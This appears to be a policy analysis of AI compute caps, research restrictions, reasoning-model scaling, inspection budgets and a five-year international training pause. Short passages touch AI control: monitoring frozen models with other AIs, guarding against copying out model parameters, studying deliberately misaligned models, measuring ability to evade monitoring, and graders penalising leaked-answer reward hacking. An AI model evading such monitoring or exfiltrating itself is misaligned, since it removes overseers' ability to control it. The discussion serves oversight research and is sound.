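METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4× when other developers' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

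Outsiders can check only part of the case for a sustained acceleration, because it rests on models that only Anthropic and METR have seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that a reader with data on public models alone could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

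Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments also grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

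Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. This speed-up would mean staff doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to explain the same doubling with less. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them more chips. Tadepalli takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post:

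progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the productivity of researchers and the company doubles their compute to match. Labour contributes 2^0.55, or 1.46×, and compute contributes 2^0.45, or 1.37×, which together double the pace. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives AI 44% and research compute 36%, with the other 20% left to other causes. METR's finding about training compute does not contradict this, since training runs and experiments are different uses of chips.

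Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and a figure for how much the company's research compute actually grew would strengthen the argument. Chips are scarce, and any used for experiments can't serve customers or train models. If Anthropic raised its research compute by less than its researchers' productivity, AI accounts for more of the acceleration. A cap on research compute would remove much of the acceleration if that compute accounted for over a third of it, but little if labour accounted for nearly all of it.

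The formula also shows how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to offset a cap. Cutting research compute 4.4× slows the search for methods by 4.4^0.45, or 1.9×. To restore the old pace, researchers would have to become 3.4 times as productive as they were when the cap began, which may not seem far away compared with Cotra's tenfold.

But AI agents that do research also need chips. Under the proposal, agents working on capabilities use the same capped share of compute as the company's experiments. If agents did all the research and their output fell in proportion to the chips they ran on, a 4.4× cut would reduce labour as well as compute, and progress would slow by 4.4× instead of 1.9×. Automation would therefore make the cap slow progress more at first. It could later have the opposite effect, because better models get more research done per chip, but the cap also delays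 those models.

The effect of a cap on research compute depends heavily on whether ideas can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. METR's finding of no bottleneck does not show which model is right, because it describes a company that was free to add chips.

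While a cap is in force, an inspectorate could collect evidence on how far AI has taken over research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking this with measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, because benchmark scores may not reflect what happens inside companies. Governments could also limit the labour AI contributes to research by regulating which models may do it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (AI Futures Project, 2026) rates compute caps as about equal to such rules or slightly better, and considers a combination of the two ideal.

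### Restricting the research itself

Because half of Barnett's methods needed so little computation, some researchers want governments to restrict research as well as chips, as the MIRI draft would. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that better data, like better algorithms, would keep AI advancing under a limit on compute alone. Lifland worries about the overhang of unused methods that builds up if a rule delays training runs but lets research continue, partly because rivals could steal those methods in the meantime. A cap on research compute reduces the overhang without banning any particular idea, while a ban on research would also cover small experiments.

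Enforcing such a ban is harder. Scher describes 28 ways to verify one but leaves open which research it would cover. Some, such as protected whistleblower channels, interviews with researchers and international search warrants, are for finding secret projects. Others, such as resident auditors and AI systems that screen company code, apply to companies that declare themselves. A third group checks what declared chips are doing, and a fourth is meant to keep the most useful research models and methods from spreading.

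Many of these have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspections between states have a less encouraging record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, but none ever has. Scher concedes that some of the 28 are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable.

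Inspectors are more likely to detect large experiments than small ones. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier have to test them at scale. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were mostly scale-dependent, so researchers could not confirm them on eight chips. A ban that inspectors could enforce only against large experiments would therefore still hold back much of the progress, though it would let through improvements that take little compute to test and make small models more efficient.

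Scher also roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch. Criminal penalties might cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls that figure speculative. Automation complicates the count because anyone can copy an automated researcher, and a small one running on ordinary hardware is harder to find than a person. But governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people.

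Testing models is one of the 28 methods. If a developer's new model is much stronger than its declared compute and approved methods can explain, inspectors have a reason to look for undeclared research. This works only if they can measure the model precisely enough. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal an unexplained gain of two or three times.

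### The frontier's speed and the inspectors' workload

A cap on a share of compute affects the frontier's speed, v, very differently from a cap on an amount. In the earlier figures, the frontier moves at 1.2 powers of ten a year, with 0.7 from training compute and 0.5 from methods, while testers start 0.6 behind and gain 0.5 a year, as METR did. Suppose existing models do not improve after the cap begins, and developers divide their remaining research compute as before.

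Under a 15% share, new training runs are at first 4.4 times smaller than the largest existing ones, and methods improve at about half their old speed. Developers keep adding chips, so new models overtake the old ones after seven to eight months. Until then the frontier stands still, and the testers halve the gap to 0.3. The frontier then advances at nearly its old speed, and the gap returns to its original size about 13 months after the cap began. The delay is about eight months, a little less than Larsen and Dean's year.

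If the cap is instead fixed at 15% of the developer's compute today, regardless of what that amount can achieve later, training runs never grow and methods add about 0.26 a year. New models take two and a half years to match the old frontier. The testers catch up after 14 months and stay ahead. Two years after each cap begins, the three measures are as follows.

| Limit on research compute | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
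|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 20 months | none, the gap is widening |
| 15% of the developer's compute | 1.2 | 12 months | none, the gap is widening |
| A fixed amount, 15% of today's compute | none | none | none needed |

A regulator could keep the capped amount of compute fixed by lowering the share as the developer adds chips. If the developer's compute grew 5× a year, the share would have to fall from 15% to 3% after one year and 0.6% after two. Lifland and colleagues would have government testers measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly, so the size of the cap would depend on the inspectorate's measurements.

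AI that speeds up research is the main threat to the fixed cap. If AI made researchers 3.4 times as productive, methods would again improve at 0.5 a year, the same speed as the testers. If it made them ten times as productive, new models would match the old frontier in under nine months, before the testers reached it, and would then pull away from the testers by 0.4 a year. These figures are the worst case because they ignore the chips that AI agents would take from experiments. AI may already be speeding up research everywhere. If the doubling that METR found at Anthropic holds for every leading developer, the frontier without a cap would move at 2.4 a year, and the testers would fall behind by 1.9 a year instead of 0.7.

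A cap on research would also give the inspectorate new work. A report every two weeks with 30 project descriptions comes to 780 descriptions a year for each company, and almost 4,000 for five companies. Someone who understands AI research has to judge whether each project is what the company calls it, and the people who can do that would otherwise write tests. If audits took a fifth of the testers' time, their speed would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 a year, and under the fixed cap they would catch up in 18 months instead of 14. Larsen and Dean would give the audits to a third party, but that solves the problem only if there are enough experts to do both the audits and the tests.

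International inspectors would face more resistance than a domestic auditor. To classify an experiment, they would need to see its code and data, which developers most want to keep from rivals. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An inspectorate with staff from competing countries would ask every company for the same kind of information every two weeks.

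While the frontier isn't advancing, a cap on research compute would help testers as much as a freeze would. But most of the compute that leaves research goes to customers, whose share rises 2.7× in the example, from 19% to 51%. Customers could use it to run existing models for longer, so inspectors would have to retest those models with larger compute budgets.

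## Reasoning models: gains from post-training and from more computation per answer

Reasoning models show how much capability can come from run-time computation, which customers could still use under a cap on research compute. Since 2024, developers have greatly raised capability through post-training and more computation per answer, often with little extra pre-training.

### Higher scores from the same pre-training

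OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It was probably built on GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, but did far better on hard questions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that matching such results without reasoning techniques would have taken roughly ten times the pre-training compute. The gain depended on the subject, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Scores on one for creative writing barely changed.

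Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 help separate the effects of the two stages of training. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't measure what that stage adds. The table gives the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

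| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

At the same loss, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, with a much larger pre-training run, had a lower loss but gained only 10 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Radar Digital adds that the AECI scores come from different test settings. Reasoning models also spend more computation on each answer, so the table shows the combined effect of training and longer reasoning.

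Pre-training has also improved. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability gains have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Reasoning models may also explain part of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mainly to AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, a limit that covered post-training would have removed more of the speed-up than METR's explanation implies.

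### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

The main method behind these models needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a software bug that a set of tests will expose. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the process for a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, a short piece of text. Each training step goes as follows:

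1. The model attempts 1,568 problems 16 times each. Researchers call these attempts rollouts. The 25,000 or so rollouts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On coding tasks an AI grader also compares the passing attempts for quality, and sets the reward to zero if it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer.
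3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward of each one. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the positive attempts more likely and the text of the negative ones less likely.

The updated model then starts on the next batch. When all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model can't learn from the comparison, so Xiaomi filters out such groups. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

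Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. In a separate experiment, scores also rose with three kinds of agent software that the model had not trained with, from about 50% to 66% on average. The models wrote more tokens per task as their scores rose, so part of the gain came from working for longer.

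Good problems are also expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated workplaces in which models attempt such tasks. An inspectorate that monitored only chips would miss that spending.

### The compute that reasoning training takes

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough costs to illustrate how reasoning methods changed this. Without them, a model at GPT-4.5's level would take about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With them, the same post-training budget could be enough after only $20 million of pre-training, which cuts the total cost about ninefold.

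Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Compute for reasoning training then grew about 10× every three to five months, a rate that would give 250× to 10,000× over a full year, while pre-training compute was growing 4× to 5× a year. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and announced o3 a few months after o1.

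That growth could last only while reasoning training was small. Ord explains the arithmetic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, counting a model's pre-training as 1 and supposing that its reinforcement learning grows tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Growth of the total at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
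| equal | 2 | 1.8× |
| ten times as much | 11 | 5.5× |

The early steps used almost no compute, so a cap on total training compute would hardly have affected them. Later steps are limited by the same cap as pre-training.

xAI reached the third row in July 2025, when a chart for its Grok 4 showed about equal amounts of compute for the two stages. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. The largest shares on record for 2026 belong to Cursor, a company that adapts other developers' open-weight models for its coding tool. It spent more compute on post-training Composer 1.5 than the base model's pre-training had used, according to Digital Applied, a marketing consultancy. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Digital Applied (2026) passes on an estimate that post-training accounted for about 85% of the total, nearly six times as much as pre-training. Cursor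 does not pre-train these models, so its figures say little about the leading developers, which keep theirs secret.

### Better training or longer reasoning

Ord also tried to separate the gain from the training itself from the gain from the longer reasoning it made possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, suited this because users could set how long it reasoned. Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord took to be its base model, lay a little below the line. Training accounts for the gap between that model's score and the line at the same number of tokens, and longer reasoning accounts for the further rise along the line.

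| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics contest | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems the model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and half to more computation per answer. To isolate the effect of training, it compared the older model with Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off. Even then, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much text, so some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training came from longer answers.

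The large shares attributed to longer reasoning also depend on post-training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that models with only modest post-training, such as the original GPT-4, gained little from extra computation at run time. Models learned to use it through reinforcement learning. A ban on reinforcement learning in 2023 would therefore have blocked the gains from both post-training and longer reasoning, but a ban now would leave both in place because the trained models already exist.

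Ord concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning scales poorly. On OpenAI's published chart for o1, 100 times more reasoning computation raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Ord extends the half of the chart that covers reinforcement learning and estimates that the same rise would take 10,000 times more of it. Since developers had already used up the part of the growth that took little computation, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which takes more computation for every answer.

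Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how widely this applies. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of its chart, and the slope is based on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study, an improved form of reinforcement learning raised scores more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older form, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any run-time budget, and comparing scores at equal length tends to hide this.

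The evidence on whether gains from post-training level off is mixed. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found diminishing or saturating gains from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also cites work in which the gains saturated as both pretraining and post-training grew. But Microsoft AI (2026) reports long, steady gains for MAI-Thinking-1, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Ord's percentages describe one pair of models on three tests with short, checkable answers. They are good evidence that run-time computation matters a great deal, but weak evidence for how gains divide between post-training and run-time computation in a late-2026 model that works on a software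 project for days.

### Longer reasoning, many attempts and many agents

Besides longer reasoning and repeated attempts, inference scaling can use many copies of a model that divide up a problem and build on each other's work.

Ord observes that a hundredfold increase in the computation used for reasoning commonly raises a test score from 20% to 80%. That works out to about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase on many tests, at least in the middle of the range. This pattern fails for some models and tests. Laber and colleagues cite research in which accuracy fell once the chain of reasoning passed a certain length, an effect called overthinking.

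Many attempts help if something can tell which attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a server that either lets the intruder in or does not. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts and a 99% chance in 44. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a task may do so every time.

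Repeated attempts become impractical on problems far beyond a model's range. Laber and colleagues gave five sizes of a model family problems of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem length n, approximately as e^(−n/ν), where ν is the model's characteristic scale. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. On this approximation, a list of 5ν numbers would take about 150 attempts per success, and a list of 10ν about 22,000. Doubling the model's size raised ν by only about 1.6×, so larger models extend the range with diminishing returns.

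In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check the final proof. Scale may not fully explain the result, since the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Running agents does not change a model's parameters, so a cap on training would not limit such a run.

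Newer models also make better use of very large compute budgets. Some models improve only up to the amount of computation per task they saw in training, while others keep improving beyond it. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this second property compute extrapolation and measures it relative to a budget N, set so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. A model that improves up to 20 × N has a ceiling of 20×. The slope is the ratio of the gains beyond N to those the earlier trend predicted, so a slope of 0.5 means that extra computation yields half as much as expected.

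Tillman finds good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving near N. Developers seem to have learned to get past N only in the last twelve months, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects the limit on improvement to be high in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. Outsiders cannot tell where N lies, because developers do not publish how much computation they use on each training task. An inspectorate could require them to disclose this figure.

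### What limits on training would miss or catch

A cap on pre-training alone, or on pre-training loss, would miss both reasoning training and reasoning at run time. Kaplan warns that such a limit could push developers to intensify reinforcement learning, creating new risks for alignment and safety, Radar Digital reports. Kaplan proposes combining measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

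A cap that counts all training would catch more, but recent models need less compute than many people assumed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

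These numbers weaken the case for caps of 10^27 FLOP, which would not have applied to any of those models. They also shorten the delay that a cap of 10^24 would cause. If a frontier model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, new models under that cap would have 30 times less compute than it did, not 100 times less, and would catch up in about three-quarters of the time. McCandlish told regulators not to rely on the size of single runs, and Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June.

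A separate limit on post-training, such as the 10^23 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, would catch the reasoning training of some past models but not others. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the size of three such runs:

| Model | Reasoning training, in FLOP | Share of the base model's pre-training | Under a 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% | banned |
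| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 | under 1% | borderline |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 | under 0.01% | allowed, and too small to report |

Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively for its size, but both had first trained on reasoning written by stronger models. A limit on training compute would therefore do more to stop a developer from discovering new reasoning abilities than from copying them. This difference matters less to an inspectorate trying to catch up with the strongest model than to a government worried about how many actors will soon have a model that strong.

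Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training from use, as any such limit must. In Xiaomi's run, rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, grading for 12.7%, and updating the parameters for 43.5%. More than half of the cost therefore went to a model writing text, as it would for customers. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, updating the model on one batch takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 125 updates if it counted only the updates themselves. If it also counted rollouts and grading, and their operations were in proportion to their cost, it would allow about 54.

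Inspectors who look at chips could find reinforcement learning hard to tell apart from serving customers. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15% to 35% for pre-training, because it consists largely of inference. Its low chip use would therefore look like ordinary service. A developer could also save the work that agents do for customers, then grade it and train on it later, and only the training would change the model. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one way to enforce a pause, a rule that all chips must serve customers. Auditors would then need to trace where transcripts go and check whether the model's parameters change.

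Rules also differ on which supporting work counts towards training compute. Generating synthetic training text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but the American executive order of 2023 did not. According to Epoch AI, existing rules also leave out compute for the reward models that grade a model's attempts. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine.

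### Tools and agent software around a frozen model

A model's capability also depends on the scaffold that gives it tools, and on the instructions, reference documents and ways to check its work that it is given. Epoch AI cites the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which adds to a model's abilities without further training. In early tests, written guides to particular tasks raised agents' pass rates by about 16 percentage points.

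All of this could still improve under a moratorium on data centres or training. Agent software can be a few hundred lines of code and a guide is a text file, so governments could not find or ban them without very intrusive measures. With some improvements, performance depends on how much the user spends. If a model completes a task half the time and a program can reliably detect success, a second attempt raises the chance of success to 75% for at most double the cost.

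One reply is that the first gains in any new field tend to be the largest, and better software may soon run out of easy improvements. If improvements to everything around a frozen model were eventually worth a 2× to 3× increase in effective compute, they would add 0.3 to 0.5 powers of ten to the capability gap, which testers working at METR's speed would need between seven months and a year to close. Another reply is that coordinating many agents may work badly until models themselves improve, in which case a pause would hold back gains from coordination too.

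The other reply is that the largest gains need large clusters, which inspectors can see. Lambert (2026) observes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training is becoming too expensive for most researchers, much as pre-training did at the start of 2023. A hobbyist couldn't run 10,000 agents either. But the large clusters already exist to serve customers, and a cap on training leaves them running. Seeing a cluster does little for inspectors if the rules allow every use of it except training. This reply works only if the agreement also covers inference, or at least requires operators to report unusually large runs.

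### Why a certified model needs retesting

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network once in 100 attempts on average. Inspectors who run the task six times, as METR does, have a 94% chance of seeing only failures, and may certify that the model cannot do it. An attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting in, so the certificate would understate the risk.

Such errors can be roughly converted into effective compute. Ord cites two estimates that 1,000 times more computation at run time improves a model about as much as 100 times more in training, so each tenfold increase at run time equals about 0.67 powers of ten in training. Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 imply slightly less, about 0.4 to 0.5, since reasoning 10 to 20 times as long had about the same effect as 3× the training compute. At the 0.67 rate, a test with a hundredth of the budget that a determined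 user would buy could understate a model by about 1.3 powers of ten. That is twice the capability gap assumed at the start of the earlier examples, and 13 months of frontier progress at 1.2 powers of ten a year. A cap on research compute that raised customers' share of chips 2.7× would add about 0.3 powers of ten if customers used the increase for longer runs.

A fixed budget also buys more over time, because the price of reaching a given capability falls. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which was about three times cheaper even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given capability falls 5× to 10× a year.

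Much of that fall comes from distillation, which a full training pause would stop. Chips and the software that runs the models would still improve. The faster fall could continue for longer under a cap that allowed small new models. However, Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models are more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

The table applies these rates to a frozen frontier. It assumes that the testers start 0.6 powers of ten behind and gain 0.5 a year, that users keep spending the same amount of money, and that nothing else improves. For chip prices, it uses the same 1.5× a year as earlier. The last two rows are upper estimates because they treat every fall in price as extra computation for the strongest model.

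| Yearly fall in price | Frontier speed | Capability gap after one year | Calendar lag | Catch-up time from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, from cheaper chips alone | 0.12 | 0.22 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 5× | 0.47 | 0.57 | 13 months | about 17 years |
| 10× | 0.67 | 0.77 | 13 months | none, the gap is widening |

Calendar lag is again the same in every row, since the frontier was last at the testers' level about a month before the freeze. The other two measures depend almost entirely on whether cheaper small models count as a breach of the pause. Going by the first row, inspectors who retested whenever a user's money bought ten times as much computation would retest every five or six years under a full pause, for this reason alone. They would retest every 17 months if prices fell 5× a year, and every year if prices fell 10× a year.

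An inspectorate would have to revisit models as elicitation improved. Before 2020, thousands of researchers spent years getting the most out of a few models, such as BERT, an early language model. Today's flagship models are replaced after a few months. During a pause, researchers would return to old models with new prompts, tools and training methods, and nobody can say in advance how much more capability they would find. An inspectorate would benefit from this work only if it learned of the new techniques and reran its tests. It would also need to retest after any post-training, including small runs that developers need not report.

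### What a test at a realistic budget costs

A sensible minimum budget for a dangerous task is what a person would charge to do it, since an attacker who could hire a specialist for that sum could also spend it on a model. The earlier estimate of about a million dollars for 100 human timings, two for each of 50 long tasks, puts one attempt by a person at about $10,000. If inspectors allow the model the same sum per attempt and run each task six times, they pay

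50 × 6 × $10,000 = $3 million

for one model. That is three times the cost of the human timings, and they pay it again for every model and every retest. At the rate at which METR added models in early 2026, eight in 13 weeks, the bill would be $24 million a quarter. A pause would cut it to a single round for each existing model, which is one of the clearest savings that a limit on training offers to testers.

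Inspectors with this budget would still miss some capabilities. Epoch AI uses the example of a task that the first capable model can do only for $50,000. Inspectors running a $10,000 test would record a failure. If prices fell 5× a year, the task would cost $10,000 a year later, and anyone with the inspectors' budget could then have a model do it.

Inspectors could save money by measuring at two smaller budgets and extending the line. A round of attempts at $100 each costs $30,000 and a round at $1,000 each costs $300,000, which together is about a ninth of the cost of the full test. The estimate is accurate only if the line stays straight for the last tenfold increase. Overthinking could bend it down, and it could bend up if the starting budgets were too small for the task. For the tasks that matter most, such as finding a way into a power grid's control system, inspectors would probably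 have to pay for the full test.

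## A five-year pause and the restart after it

A training pause lasting years would give testers time to work through every existing model. The most detailed account of a long pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that recommends a policy called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In the early 2030s they let AI advance under a shared capability ceiling that both raise at the same time and rate. They pause in 2035, when models reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

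### What stops and what continues

The pause stops the training of more capable models, but companies keep selling the ones they have, and the economy keeps growing very fast. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chip factories keep running, but every new chip goes to a licensed data centre that the other country may audit.

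Safety research expands, and the frozen models do most of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, describes the precautions. The models work in guarded data centres with network links so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned models, under tight control, to study their behaviour.

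The inspectors' first job is to find the chips. The AI Futures Project expects sales records and the size and power use of large data centres to reveal 98.5% of them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods has inspectors visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering, check that no large training run is under way and certify model evaluations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would also let inspectors question employees and work alongside them on site.

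Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to pause for much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5% of chips could also support a secret project, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need more than a decade to become decisive. Better chips and methods would also weaken the agreement over time, just as they would weaken a compute cap.

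### How long the agreement could hold

Gan tests agreements of this kind with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Compute doubles every six months in both, whether or not they pause, because chip production continues. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability rises each month by

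φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5,

where φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability F. It grows tenfold between 0 and 1. Because of the exponent, four times the compute only doubles the speed.

The follower's capability rises each month by

own research + 0.106 × (gap to the leader).

The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so if the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up from six months behind.

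Suppose both countries honestly pause at first. The gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 catches up with the paused leader in 8.61 months, and one that starts at month 24 does so in 5.74 months.

Gan then asks whether a country would gain by cheating. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, both return to the race. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to detect cheating, so keeping the chance at 32% takes more monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the follower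 needs 6.89 months to catch up.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
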